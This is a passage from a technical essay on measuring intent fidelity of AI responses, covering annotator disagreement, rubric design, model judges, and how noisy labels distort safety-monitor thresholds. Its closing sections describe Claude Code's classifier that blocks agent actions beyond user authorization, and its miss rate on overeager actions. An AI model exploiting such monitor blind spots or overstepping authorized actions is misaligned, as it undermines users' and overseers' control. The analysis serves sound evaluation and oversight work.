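Merging comparisons also hides responses that came second but were acceptable. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 people in Malaysia to judge whether responses to 107 prompts were acceptable. Each prompt had three responses, and three people judged them. On 79% of the prompts, a majority accepted at least two responses, so choosing a single winner would discard at least one that most people accepted. The researchers give the example of the date of Malaysia's independence. Both 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when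 it joined with other territories to form Malaysia, are reasonable answers.

The 79% mainly reflects how readily participants accepted responses. They accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of prompts would still have had two or more responses with majority support. The figure doesn't show that particular groups supported particular answers. The researchers rely on participants' written reasons for that claim. Still, as the ratings of losing deliverables in GDPval showed, a response can lose a comparison without failing the user.

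For intent fidelity, individual labels are most useful for showing where the developer needs more information. If the two annotators who failed the coffee answer wrote that it ignored blood pressure, the developer knows what to ask the user. If they wrote that it was badly formatted, the developer could ask whether the user cares about the format. If one of them misread the answer, a second look would fix the label without involving the user. A recorded label of "good", or even "40% failure", doesn't show which of these the developer should do.

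## How rubrics change the labels

A developer can also reduce disagreement by rewriting the rubric, without learning anything new about the user. Whether this makes the labels more accurate depends on what annotators are now told to look for.

### Asking for opinions or imposing a rule

*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2022) distinguishes two kinds of guideline. Under descriptive guidelines, annotators give their own views, which the labels record. Under prescriptive guidelines, all annotators apply one view set out for them. The table shows how each kind might work for the antioxidant answer to the coffee question.

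| Guideline | Kind | Likely labels from five annotators |
|---|---|---|
| "Would this answer have satisfied you?" | Descriptive | Split, depending on their health and tastes |
| "Assume a healthy adult unless the prompt says otherwise" | Prescriptive | All pass |
| "Fail health advice that ignores common conditions" | Prescriptive | All fail |

Annotators would agree almost perfectly under either prescriptive rule, but the two rules would produce opposite labels. The first rule gives the wrong label for the user with hypertension, and the second gives the wrong label for the healthy user.

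To compare the two kinds, Röttger and colleagues had three groups of 20 crowdworkers label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not.

| Instructions | Percent agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Give your personal feeling | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply detailed written criteria | 93.7% | 0.78 |
| Apply a one-sentence definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Annotators given the short definition did no better than those asked for their opinions, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed on. The researchers infer that annotators with little guidance fall back on their own views. An instruction such as "decide whether the response served the user's intent" may be too short to prevent this. The researchers chose posts that had split earlier annotators two to one, so detailed criteria might make less difference on ordinary material.

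Röttger and colleagues designed the distinction between descriptive and prescriptive annotation for questions on which several views are valid, but in intent fidelity only the user's view counts. A prescriptive guideline can still specify what evidence annotators should use and when they should answer "unclear", but any default assumption it sets about the user will be wrong for some users.

### Deleting one part of a complete request

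In the study of dimension-level scoring described in the first section, Peng wrote out each request in full before deleting one of its eight parts, and so knew the intent behind each shortened request without having to guess. The 30 tasks covered travel, business analysis and technical documentation, and Peng never deleted the part that named the task.

One model, DeepSeek-V3, scored all 2,880 outputs. It first gave each an overall score from 1 to 5, then scored every part 0, 0.5 or 1 against the complete request. Peng combined the part scores into a weighted average and counted anything below 0.8 as a shortfall. By this measure, 58.6% of the English outputs had a shortfall despite a perfect overall score. The overall score barely distinguished between outputs, since 84.7% of the Chinese ones received a 5.

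The table compares the model's average overall scores with those of the two human raters, who checked 60 outputs without seeing the model's scores.

| Outputs | Number | Rater A | Rater B | Model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model gave 5 overall, but under 0.8 on the parts | 25 | 3.04 | 3.20 | 5.00 |
| Model gave 5 overall and at least 0.9 on the parts | 15 | 3.67 | 4.13 | 5.00 |
| Written from the complete request | 10 | 4.20 | 3.60 | 4.90 |
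| Model gave 3 or less overall | 10 | 2.40 | 3.60 | 3.00 |

The raters scored outputs with a measured shortfall 1.88 points lower than the model did. They were also stricter than the model about outputs with no measured shortfall, giving them an average of 3.90. The missing content therefore seems to account for only about 0.8 of the 1.88 points.

The raters' kappa on the overall score was 0.006, which is no better than chance. On the itemized score, their ratings had a Spearman correlation of 0.478. Peng takes this as a sign that itemized scoring is more stable, but kappa, in its basic form, counts only identical scores as agreement, while a Spearman correlation measures whether raters put outputs in the same order. If one rater gives four outputs 1, 2, 3 and 4 and another gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5, the correlation is 1 but kappa is −0.23. A fair comparison would use the same statistic for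 both scores.

Some of the disagreement about overall scores was nevertheless real. Rater B gave the same average score to outputs written from complete requests and outputs the model had scored lowest, while Rater A's average scores for the two groups differed by 1.8 points. This may be partly because Rater A already knew Peng's eight-part framework and Rater B did not.

The comparison between people and the model is better evidence for itemized scoring because it uses the same statistic for both kinds of score. The correlation was 0.695 for itemized scores and 0.251 for overall scores. But the model gave at least 40 of the 60 outputs an overall score of 5, which left little variation to correlate. The result may therefore reflect a weakness in this model's overall scores rather than in overall scores generally. Peng discloses co-founding a company that develops tools for writing structured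 prompts.

Peng's itemized result seems to conflict with UXBench, where scoring with multi-part rubrics caught fewer bad cases than a yes-or-no verdict did. This may be because Peng's items came from the request itself, while the UXBench rubrics scored general qualities.

An intent written by a researcher may also differ from a real user's. Peng's sample request for a New York travel guide asks for 10 to 15 restaurants and 3,000 to 4,000 words, but a real traveler might be happy with eight restaurants. The request also describes its audience as first-time and returning tourists, including solo travelers, couples, families and groups of friends. That description is so broad that deleting it would hardly change what a good guide contains.

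### Can a model be blamed for missing a deleted part?

If a model writes for the wrong audience because the prompt no longer names one, the intent-fidelity label should still record a failure, because the response failed the user. Whether the model is to blame depends on whether it could have worked out the audience or asked about it.

Peng used two models to classify which parts of each request were predictable from the task's title and subject area alone. Neither model ever classified the audience or the required quantities as predictable, though agreement between the models was low (kappa 0.33). It would be unfair to fault a model for not guessing those details. It could have output a clarifying question or stated its assumptions, but the study scored a single output per prompt, so a clarifying question would probably have scored badly.

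The judge's perfect overall scores may be defensible for a similar reason. It gave the overall score first and received more information at each later stage, so it may have been comparing the output with the shortened request. If so, part of the gap between the two scores comes from the judge having less information when it gave the overall score, rather than from itemizing.

Many of the shortfalls, however, can't be due to the deleted part alone. If all eight parts had equal weight, missing one completely would still leave a score of 0.875. An output below 0.8 must have fallen short on something else too, unless the deleted part carried more than a fifth of the weight. Peng also reports that deletion raised the itemized score by an average of 0.118 in 795 combinations of task, model and deleted part, and lowered it by an average of 0.061 in the other 1,725, which works out to an overall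 average drop of only about 0.005. The 58.6% figure is therefore evidence that a perfect overall score can hide missing content, but not that models fail because users leave things out.

A developer can record separately whether the response failed and whether the necessary information was available. Failures matter for monitoring whether or not the information was available, because the user got the wrong thing either way. In training, penalizing a model for every wrong guess about an unstated fact may teach it to write for the most common kind of user. It would be fairer to penalize it for neither asking about the fact nor stating its assumption.

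### How judges read OpenAI's Model Spec

Judges can disagree even when they have a long, detailed rubric. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave three judges the full text of OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document describing how the company's models should behave. The judges labelled 5,000 responses by OpenAI models as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous, and the researchers counted non-compliant and ambiguous responses as problematic.

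| Judges | Percent agreement |
|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet and o3 | 67.5% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72.4% |
| o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 76.8% |

Fleiss' kappa for all three judges was 0.42. Claude flagged 48.1% of responses, o3 35.5% and Gemini 36.5%, but Claude's greater strictness explains only part of the disagreement, because o3 also flagged responses that Claude passed. If agreement means that both judges flagged a response or both passed it, then o3 flagged and Claude passed about 9.9% of all responses, while Claude flagged and o3 passed about 22.5%.

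The researchers checked the disagreements and attributed most of them to different readings of the document rather than to oversights. They give three examples of wording that caused a split:

- **Factual accuracy.** A parent asked for a homeschool science curriculum without evolution or climate change. The response complied, and o3 passed it because nothing in it was false. Claude failed it because leaving out established theories made it less accurate. The judges disagreed about whether the principle covers omissions.
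- **Regulated advice.** A user asked how a bank's loan algorithm works and received a simplified teaching example. Claude accepted this as educational, while o3 treated it as financial advice that needed a disclaimer. The judges disagreed about when the disclaimer rule applies.
- **Conflicting principles.** A user wanted a great-grandmother's account of surviving the Holocaust rewritten in slang and emojis, and the model declined. Gemini cited a passage that lets the assistant push back like a "conscientious employee". Claude cited an exception that allows it to transform text the user supplies. Both passages apply, and the judges gave priority to different ones.

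A developer could fix the first two problems by adding a definition or an example. To fix the third, they would have to decide which principle takes priority. These labels concern compliance with a policy that includes limits on what users may have, but an intent-fidelity rubric can have the same gaps. For instance, annotators can't tell from "Includes everything the user needs" whether a missing warning counts as a failure.

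The agreement rates probably understate how often these judges would agree on everyday requests, because the researchers generated scenarios that forced a choice between two values. The judges are also 2025 models, and newer ones may read the document more consistently.

Unanimous verdicts could also hide differences in how useful the responses were. In one scenario, a user in danger asked how to build a weapon for self-defense. All the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun, but some suggested safer forms of protection and others offered no alternative. The judges labelled every response compliant, although some would have been far more useful to the user.

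### Meta's rubrics for expert writing

Li, Jin and colleagues found in *Aligning Autoresearch* (first published by Meta in September 2026) that a standard rubric systematically favored AI-written text over expert text. They removed one section, such as the abstract or conclusion, from published computer science papers and had a model write a replacement of similar length. GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 4.8 served as both writers and judges. When a judge simply chose the better version, it preferred the model's text in 63.5% to 84.6% of cases, depending on the combination of writer and judge. When the judge used a rubric generated for each paper, the model's text scored higher in 100% of cases.

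The instructions for generating those rubrics caused the problem. They called for the concrete claims, methods and results that a strong section of this particular paper "must convey". The resulting rubrics were checklists of the paper's content, so a section scored well if it summarized the whole paper. The experts lost points for omitting details they had deliberately left for other sections.

The researchers then had another model, Kimi K2.6, repeatedly revise the instructions so that the human sections would score higher than the model-written ones. In each round, Kimi K2.6 received the current instructions, the scores, and the judge's reasons for them, starting with the cases where the human text had lost by the most. The researchers used eight papers for revision and five others for testing. On the test papers, the average human score rose from 3.4 to 5.0 out of 10, while the average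 score for the model-written sections fell from 7.6 to 2.7.

The revised instructions accept that leaving something out can be a sign of good judgment, and they penalize material that belongs in another section. A single misplaced detail can limit a criterion's score to 5. The instructions also say an abstract may report broad gains but not exact numerical results. Some readers want those numbers, so the new rubric may fail abstracts that serve these readers well.

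The reversal doesn't by itself show that the new rubric is more accurate, because the researchers assumed that the human sections were better and chose instructions that agreed with that assumption. They also found that, under the new rubrics, human text scored 1.39 points higher than GPT-5.6's for well-written papers but only 0.37 higher for poorly written ones, as expected if the rubrics measure quality. However, a model rated how well written the papers were.

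Training a model against one set of rubrics raised its score on them partly at the expense of qualities measured by another set. On a scale where human writing scores 10, the first round of training raised the model to 11.0 on the rubrics it had trained on. On a second set, designed to catch its remaining weaknesses, its score fell from 10.4 before training to 7.0. A second round of training brought the score on the second set back up.

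The researchers preferred the trained model's writing to the untrained model's 16 times to 2 for sections of their own papers and 19 times to 1 for stories. Novaknown's *A Potential Solution to AI Slop* (2026) points out that these 38 judgments are the only human evidence. None of them compares expert text with AI text, so they don't directly test whether the rubric ranks the two correctly.

### Agreement and validity

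A label is valid here if it measures whether the response served the user. Meta's first rubric shows how precise criteria can reduce validity. Checking whether a section mentions a method is easier than judging whether the author was right to leave it out. A rubric for the coffee question could similarly require two health effects, no false statements and fewer than 200 words. Annotators would rarely disagree, but the antioxidant answer would pass regardless of the user's blood pressure.

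*Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) reports that clarifying rubrics without using any human labels increased model judges' agreement with each other but not with people. One reason may be that judges react more to the rubric's wording than to the response. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) trained classifiers that could partly predict judges' scores from the rubric text alone. Judges also often kept the same verdict when the researchers reversed either the response or the criterion. Two judges that react to the same wording could therefore agree without having properly assessed the response.

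Replacing a model judge with a person doesn't make up for a poor rubric. For *RubricBench* (2026), two experienced annotators compared responses using rubrics written by people and rubrics generated by Gemini. They struggled with the poor generated ones, and the researchers concluded that the main obstacle was rubric quality rather than the evaluator's reasoning.

Still, vague criteria are no more reliable. If annotators apply a criterion so differently that they agree only by chance, their labels can't all match what the user wanted. *Agreement Without Alignment* cites CalibratedRubric, a method that raised agreement with human labels on one benchmark by discarding criteria that judges applied inconsistently. It also cites a study in which adding examples and context to rubrics tended to bring model scores closer to human ones, while making the rubrics more complex had the opposite effect.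 Precise criteria can serve the user too, as when physicians require a response to ask about a relevant condition.

A developer who keeps only the criteria annotators agree on could end up with a rubric that measures only whether the response followed the literal request, because annotators will probably disagree most about things the prompt leaves unstated, such as how much detail the user needed. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of rubrics, describes RIFT, a framework that treats failures of reliability and failures of content validity as separate categories, and a developer needs to check for both.

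### Testing a revised rubric against users' labels

A developer can check for lost validity by comparing the old and new rubrics with first-party labels:

1. Collect responses that users have labelled themselves, preferably after writing down their purpose before seeing the response.
2. Keep these labels away from whoever revises the rubric, so that the revision can't simply fit them.
3. Randomly assign annotators to the old or new rubric and have both groups label the same responses.
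4. Measure how often annotators agree with each other and how often they agree with the users, counting failures and good responses separately.

Suppose users label 200 responses and report 40 failures. In 20 of these, the response omitted something the prompt explicitly requested. In the other 20, it had the wrong level of detail for the user. Annotators using the old rubric judge whether the response met the user's needs, while those using the new one check only whether it includes every requested item. The results below are hypothetical and based on the assumption that annotators' errors are independent.

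| | Old rubric | New rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Missing-item failures caught | 16 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Wrong-detail failures caught | 14 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Good responses wrongly failed | 8 of 160 | 4 of 160 |
| Kappa between two annotators | 0.51 | 0.82 |
| Percent agreement with users | 91% | 88% |
| Kappa with users | 0.71 | 0.56 |

Annotators agree with each other much more under the new rubric, but they catch only 20 of the 40 failures, compared with 30 under the old one. Overall agreement with users falls by just three percentage points, which could easily be chance in a sample of 200. The loss is much clearer when failures are examined separately, and reading the missed cases would show that they all concern the level of detail.

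The developer could then keep the new criterion and add one about detail, with examples of how to infer what the user needed. If annotators still can't apply the detail criterion consistently, the prompt may not contain enough information, and the developer would have to ask users how much detail they wanted. If annotators agree more with both each other and users, the revision is probably an improvement. If they agree more only with each other, the new wording has made their verdicts more uniform but not more accurate.

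Users can miss errors in a response, so annotators using a rubric that catches real mistakes may agree less with users' initial judgments. Before rejecting a revised rubric, the developer should show users the annotators' reasons and ask them to judge the disputed cases again. If a user still says the response did what they needed, the criterion that caused the disagreement doesn't belong in the rubric for that request.

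## How wrong labels distort a monitor's threshold

Developers usually choose a monitor's threshold by running the monitor on labelled responses, so mistakes in the labels can lead them to choose the wrong threshold. When failures are rare, the threshold can be far off even if almost all the labels are right.

### Reading a threshold off labelled data

A developer who wants to limit false alarms chooses a tolerable false-positive rate, such as 0.1%, and sets the threshold so that the monitor flags no more than one in a thousand of the responses labelled good. A developer who wants to limit missed failures chooses a required recall, such as 80%, and lowers the threshold until the monitor flags 80% of the responses labelled as failures.

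Both methods treat the labels as correct. In an invented example where some labels are wrong, 100 of 10,000 responses are real failures, and the labels have a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%.

| | Real failures | Good responses | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled as failures | 80 | 198 | 278 |
| Labelled as good | 20 | 9,702 | 9,722 |

Although 97.8% of the labels are right, 198 of the 278 responses labelled as failures (71%) are good. Accuracy, like percent agreement, is a poor guide when failures are rare. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) makes the same point about model judges.

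### Deriving the measured rates

Suppose that at some threshold the monitor has true recall r and true false-positive rate f. Prevalence is π, label sensitivity is s and label specificity is c. Assume that label errors and monitor errors are independent given the truth. The monitor is then as likely to flag real failures that the labels missed as those they caught, and as likely to flag wrongly labelled good responses as correctly labelled ones.

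The responses labelled as failures are a mixture of real failures, which make up πs of all responses, and good ones, which make up (1 − π)(1 − c). The monitor flags a share r of the real failures and a share f of the good responses, so

measured recall = [πsr + (1 − π)(1 − c)f] / [πs + (1 − π)(1 − c)]

The responses labelled good are a mixture too, which gives

measured false-positive rate = [π(1 − s)r + (1 − π)cf] / [π(1 − s) + (1 − π)c]

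Suppose a monitor has a true recall of 90% and a true false-positive rate of 1%. Among the 278 responses labelled as failures, it flags 72 of the 80 real failures and about 2 of the 198 good responses that were mislabelled. Its measured recall is therefore 74 / 278, or about 27%. Among the 9,722 responses labelled good, it flags 18 of the 20 failures that were mislabelled and about 97 of the others, so its measured false-positive rate is 115 / 9,722, or about 1.2%. With perfect labels, a monitor that caught only 27% of failures would have the same measured recall.

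Medical researchers have the same problem when they test a new diagnostic method against an imperfect older one. Subtil, Oliveira and Pacheco (2016), in *The cost of not having a perfect reference in diagnostic accuracy studies*, derive equivalent formulas. They show that when errors are independent, a useful test's measured recall is never above its true recall, and its measured false-positive rate is never below the true rate. *Measuring Diagnostic Test Performance Using Imperfect Reference Tests* (2022) calls such measurements "apparent" and warns that treating them as true values can be severely misleading.

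### What happens to the threshold

The table below adds invented error rates for the same monitor at other thresholds. The developer sees only the last two columns.

| Threshold | True recall | True false-positive rate | Measured recall | Measured false-positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 30% | 0.02% | 9% | 0.08% |
| 0.95 | 50% | 0.1% | 14% | 0.2% |
| 0.70 | 90% | 1% | 27% | 1.2% |
| 0.40 | 98% | 20% | 42% | 20% |
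| 0.10 | 100% | 72% | 80% | 72% |

A developer who requires 80% recall could set the threshold at 0.70, where the monitor catches 90 of the 100 failures and flags 99 good responses. But recall measured with the flawed labels is only 27% at that threshold, so the developer lowers the threshold to 0.10. The monitor then catches the remaining ten failures but flags about 7,100 good responses.

A better monitor would hardly help. To reach a measured recall of 80%, a monitor has to flag about 222 of the 278 labelled failures, but only 80 of the 278 are real. Even a monitor that catches every real failure must therefore flag about 142 of the 198 good responses wrongly labelled as failures, or 72%. If errors are independent, those 198 are typical of good responses, so the monitor must flag about 72% of all good responses. Flagging 80% of all responses at random would also meet the requirement. The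 developer would probably abandon the monitor rather than accept so many false alarms, even though it works well.

The developer allows a false-positive rate of 0.1%. The monitor's true rate meets this limit at a threshold of 0.95, where it catches 50% of failures. But the measured rate is 0.2%, because when the monitor flags a failure that annotators missed, the developer counts it as a false alarm. Raising the threshold to 0.99 brings the measured rate under the limit, but the monitor then catches only 30% of failures.

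The limit allows fewer than ten flags among the 9,722 responses labelled good, but 20 of those responses are real failures. Even a monitor that never flags a truly good response must therefore leave more than half of the 20 unflagged. If errors are independent, these 20 are typical of all failures, so the monitor must miss more than half of all real failures. This problem is harder to notice than many false alarms because the monitor appears to be meeting its target.

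### Why rare failures make label specificity so important

With the threshold held at 0.70, changing one feature of the example at a time shows which label errors do the most damage.

| Change to the example | Measured recall (true value 90%) | Measured false-positive rate (true value 1%) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 27% | 1.2% |
| Label sensitivity 100% instead of 80% | 31% | 1.0% |
| Label specificity 99.9% instead of 98% | 80% | 1.2% |
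| Prevalence 10% instead of 1% | 74% | 3.0% |
| Prevalence 50% instead of 1% | 88% | 16% |

There are 99 good responses for every failure, so even a tiny error rate on good responses produces many wrong failure labels. Reducing the share of good responses that annotators label as failures from 2% to 0.1% would bring the monitor's measured recall most of the way to its true value, while catching every real failure would barely improve it. Missed failures mainly affect the measured false-positive rate, and this effect grows as failures become more common.

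Pinterest uses a language model to label a daily sample of content, and estimates from those labels how often users see content that breaks its rules. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) calculates that if 0.1% of content breaks a rule, wrongly marking 0.1% of the acceptable content as violating makes about half of the marked items wrong. Pinterest therefore writes its labelling prompts to minimize false positives while keeping recall acceptable.

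*Impact of Label Noise from Large Language Models Generated Annotations* (Chavoshi, Trivedi et al., 2025) simulated the effect of wrong labels in radiology, where developers use language models to extract diagnoses from written reports and then test diagnostic models against them. The simulation used 10,000 synthetic cases and assumed independent errors. With disease present in 10% of cases, reducing label specificity from 100% to 90% lowered a perfect model's measured sensitivity (its recall) from 100% to about 53%, although the labels still caught every case of disease. Direct calculation gives the same result, because the labels mark 1,000 diseased cases and 900 healthy ones as positive, and the perfect model flags only the diseased ones. The paper's abstract gives the label specificity as 95%, but that would produce a measured sensitivity of 69%. At a prevalence of 1%, labels with 90%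 specificity would lower the perfect model's measured sensitivity to 9%.

More labels of the same quality wouldn't fix this. Chavoshi and colleagues also ran 5,000 random trials for each setting with a diagnostic model whose true sensitivity was 95%. At 10% prevalence, when label specificity was below 95%, every trial gave a sensitivity below the true value.

Developers can easily overlook the problem if they check their labels on a sample with many failures. In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) measured how misleading such a check can be. Their rule scanned stock-index futures prices for jumps caused by economic announcements, and each detection could be checked against the official announcement dates.

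| Dates searched | Share with a real announcement | Share of detections that were false |
|---|---|---|
| Scheduled Federal Reserve meetings | 100% | 0% |
| First Fridays of the month | 82% | 9.0% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of the month | 10.5% | 81.7% |

Averaging the results for the first two sets of dates would suggest that 95.5% of detections in the third were real, but only 18.3% were. The labels in the invented example have the same weakness. In a sample that was half failures, about 98% of the responses labelled as failures would be real failures, compared with 29% in the full set of 10,000.

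### Scores learned from noisy labels

Wrong labels can also distort the scores themselves if the developer trains the monitor on them. Suppose the monitor learns to output the probability that a response will get a failure label. A response can get that label because it failed and the labelling process caught it, or because it was good and the process made a mistake. Adding the two probabilities gives

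P(label) = s × P(failure) + (1 − c) × [1 − P(failure)]

which simplifies to

P(label) = (s + c − 1) × P(failure) + (1 − c)

*Learning from Binary Labels with Instance-Dependent Corruption* (Menon, van Rooyen and Natarajan, 2016) proves a more general version in which label error rates can vary across responses.

With a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 98%, the formula becomes 0.78 × P(failure) + 0.02, so a response with a 50% chance of failure scores 0.41. A developer who wants to flag every response that is more likely than not to have failed should set the cut-off at 0.41. If they leave it at 0.5, the monitor will pass responses with up to a 62% chance of failure.

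The problem is worse at high cut-offs. An intended cut-off of 0.9 has to drop to 0.72, and a developer who left it at 0.9 would get no flags, because even a certain failure scores only 0.80. Very low cut-offs have to rise slightly, for example from 0.05 to 0.059. Menon and colleagues show that when labels are equally likely to be wrong about failures and good responses, a cut-off of t becomes t + e(1 − 2t), where e is the shared error rate. In that case, only a cut-off of 0.5 stays the same.

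The same formula applies to the failure rate for a whole set. In the example, the real failure rate of 1% appears as 2.78% in the labels. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) uses this conversion to calculate the failure rate a noisy judge would report for a model exactly at its permitted limit. *Robust Classification with Noisy Labels Based on Posterior Maximization* (2025) adjusts a trained model's scores to remove the effect of label noise.

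If label error rates are the same for all responses, the conversion changes the monitor's scores but not their order. The most likely failures still rank highest, so a developer who set the threshold using a separate set of correct labels would flag the right responses.

A monitor's ranking of responses can change when some failures are harder to label than others. Suppose labels identify 95% of failures that are visible in the exchange but only 10% of those that depend on an unstated fact, such as the coffee drinker's blood pressure. Specificity is 98% in both cases. A response with a 60% chance of a hidden failure then scores 0.07, while one with a 20% chance of a visible failure scores 0.21. The monitor ranks the second response higher although the first is three times as likely to have failed, and no single threshold can correct this ranking.

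Menon and colleagues prove that wrong labels preserve the ranking of responses by chance of failure if, among other conditions, labels are wrong most often on responses that are close to an even chance of failure. This condition may fit annotators who struggle with borderline cases, but it doesn't fit those who confidently miss a failure because they pictured the wrong user.

### Random errors in calibration labels

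Some methods set a threshold that keeps the error rate among the outputs it lets through below a chosen limit, with a stated guarantee. Two experiments tested how random label errors affect such thresholds. In both, a stricter threshold lets fewer outputs through, so it corresponds to a monitor that flags more.

*IntroConformal* (Atabuzzaman, Alexander and Thomas, 2026) describes a system that filters false statements out of image descriptions written by the model LLaVA-1.5. The system splits each description into separate claims, asks the same model whether each claim is true, and uses the probability of a "yes" as the score. It removes claims that score below a threshold and gives no description if no claims remain. The researchers set the threshold on 400 labelled images, then flipped some of those labels at random and set it again. They measured the results on 100 other images with unaltered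 labels.

| Labels flipped | Threshold | Average error rate in descriptions | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.940 | 5.4% | 25.0% |
| 5% | 0.956 | 1.2% | 53.5% |
| 10% | 0.961 | 0.1% | 67.8% |
| 15% | 0.964 | Under 0.1% | 77.1% |

Randomly flipped labels made the surviving claims look less accurate than they were, so the method chose a stricter threshold. The error rate stayed within its limit, but the system withheld about three-quarters of the descriptions instead of a quarter. The method could always meet its limit by withholding more, because a withheld description counts as zero errors in the average. The threshold rose by only 0.024, so a developer looking at that number alone might not notice how many more descriptions were being withheld.

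Badshah, Emami and Sajjad (2026), in *SCOPE*, tested a model judge that picks the better of two responses and abstains when it is unsure. They set the threshold from human preferences so that at most 10% of the accepted verdicts would be wrong. With a share e of the labels flipped at random, verdicts with a true error rate of x appear to have an error rate of

e + (1 − 2e)x

When 5% of the labels are flipped, keeping the apparent error rate under 10% requires a true error rate of at most 5.6%. Badshah and colleagues measured rates of 4.6% to 5.6%, which fits the formula closely. When 10% are flipped, even perfect verdicts would appear wrong 10% of the time, so a threshold can pass only if the accepted verdicts happen to include fewer flipped labels than average. In the most striking case, the judge Qwen2.5-32B accepted 98% of RewardBench comparisons with the original labels, 15% with a tenth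 of the labels flipped, and almost none with 15% flipped.

Both teams point out that the error limit held, and Badshah and colleagues call this the desirable way to fail. *Label Noise Robustness of Conformal Prediction* (2022) similarly concludes that noisy labels usually make a wider family of methods with such guarantees more cautious, except in a few cases of adversarial noise. But this caution only protects against the error the developer chose to limit. If the developer limits false alarms, as in the 0.1% example, a more cautious monitor flags less and misses more failures.

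### Systematic errors in the labels

Randomly flipped labels make rare failures look more common, but errors that mostly mislabel failures as "good" can make them look rarer. Atabuzzaman and colleagues warn that such systematic errors could lead their method to choose too lenient a threshold.

Model judges often accept invalid outputs. In *Beyond Consensus: Mitigating the Agreeableness Bias in LLM Judge Evaluations*, Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) had 14 models check feedback that language models had written on 366 faulty student programs. Human experts had found about 7.5% of the feedback invalid. Most judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected the largest share of invalid feedback (53.5%) but accepted the smallest share of valid feedback (83.8%).

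If invalid feedback counts as a failure, such a judge has a label sensitivity of at most 25% and a label specificity of about 96%. Suppose a developer uses labels with exactly these rates to choose a threshold at which no more than 10% of the unflagged responses are failures. If x is the true share of failures among those responses, the labels report

0.25x + 0.04(1 − x) = 0.04 + 0.21x

This reaches 10% only when x is about 29%, so the developer would accept a threshold that lets through nearly three times as many failures as intended.

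Whether wrong labels make the threshold too strict or too loose also depends on the failure rate the developer allows. If the developer allowed only 3%, the same labels would make every threshold look unacceptable, because they would mark 4% of the unflagged responses as failures even if none were. These labels overstate failure rates below about 5% and understate higher ones. When both labels are equally likely to be flipped, every failure rate below 50% is overstated, which is why the two calibration experiments found only stricter thresholds. *Adaptive conformal classification with noisy labels* (2023) likewise finds that label noise can make a method's guarantee either too cautious or not cautious enough.

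### Errors that the labels and the monitor share

All the calculations so far assume that the monitor doesn't make the same mistakes as the labels. But models often share errors. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found that nine judges were all wrong on 5.1% of items, while independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item.

The earlier monitor, with a recall of 90% and a false-positive rate of 1%, flags 99 good responses. Suppose the judge wrongly labels all 99 as failures, perhaps because it and the monitor both misclassify short answers as unhelpful. The monitor still catches the same share of the real failures that the judge labeled correctly as of those the judge missed.

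| | True value | Measured, independent errors | Measured, shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 90% | 27% | 62% |
| False-positive rate | 1% | 1.2% | 0.19% |

A developer who allows a false-positive rate of 0.2% would accept this threshold and get five times as many false alarms as intended. The shared mistakes therefore lower the threshold, whereas independent errors would have raised it to about 0.95 under the same false-positive limit, and the monitor would then catch only half of the failures.

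Failures that both the labels and the monitor miss affect a recall requirement in a similar way. Suppose the labels never mark a good response as a failure, but they miss 20 of the 100 real failures because these depend on facts the user left out. If the monitor's errors were independent of the label errors, its measured recall would equal its true recall. But if the monitor doesn't have those facts either, it will give the same 20 failures low scores. A developer who requires 95% recall will stop lowering the threshold once the monitor flags 76 of the 80 labelled failures, so its true recall could be as low as 76%. A lower threshold might catch some of the other 20, but the developer can't tell from the labels that one is needed.

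Subtil and colleagues extend their formulas to cover shared errors by adding this term to measured recall:

[πξ + (1 − π)ε] / P(labelled as a failure)

Here ξ and ε are covariances, which measure how much more often the monitor and the labels agree than they would if their errors were independent, ξ for real failures and ε for good responses. In the example with 99 shared false alarms, ξ is 0 and ε is 0.0098, so the term is 0.99 × 0.0098 / 0.0278, or about 0.35, which accounts for the rise in measured recall from 27% to 62%.

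This term can be positive even if the monitor doesn't resemble the judge. Subtil and colleagues note that two medical tests can be linked simply because both detect severe cases more easily than mild ones. A monitor and human annotators could be linked in the same way, since both would catch a response that ignored the question but might miss one with slightly too little detail.

The term can also be negative. This happens when the monitor is best at finding the failures that the labels miss, as in the earlier example of a monitor that could read users' past conversations. A developer who counted the extra failures it caught as false alarms would raise the threshold and miss some of the failures that only this monitor could find.

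## Setting a threshold with unreliable labels

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, has a monitor whose published error rates depend on uncertain labels. In auto mode, a classifier blocks actions it classifies as going beyond what the user authorized. This replaces most prompts for users to approve individual actions. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode by November 2026.

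### Who labelled the test actions

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the classifier treats anything the agent chose for itself as unauthorized until the user says otherwise. For example, someone who asks the agent to "clean up old branches" may want it to delete only the copies on their own machine, so the classifier should block it from deleting shared ones. A fast first stage errs toward blocking, and a slower second stage reconsiders whatever the first one flagged. Anthropic published these results in March 2026:

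| Test set | Source of the actions | Error measured | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 real actions | Anthropic employees' sessions | Harmless actions blocked | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| 52 real overeager actions | Sessions where an employee denied the action or it was flagged later | Overeager actions allowed | 6.6% | 17% |

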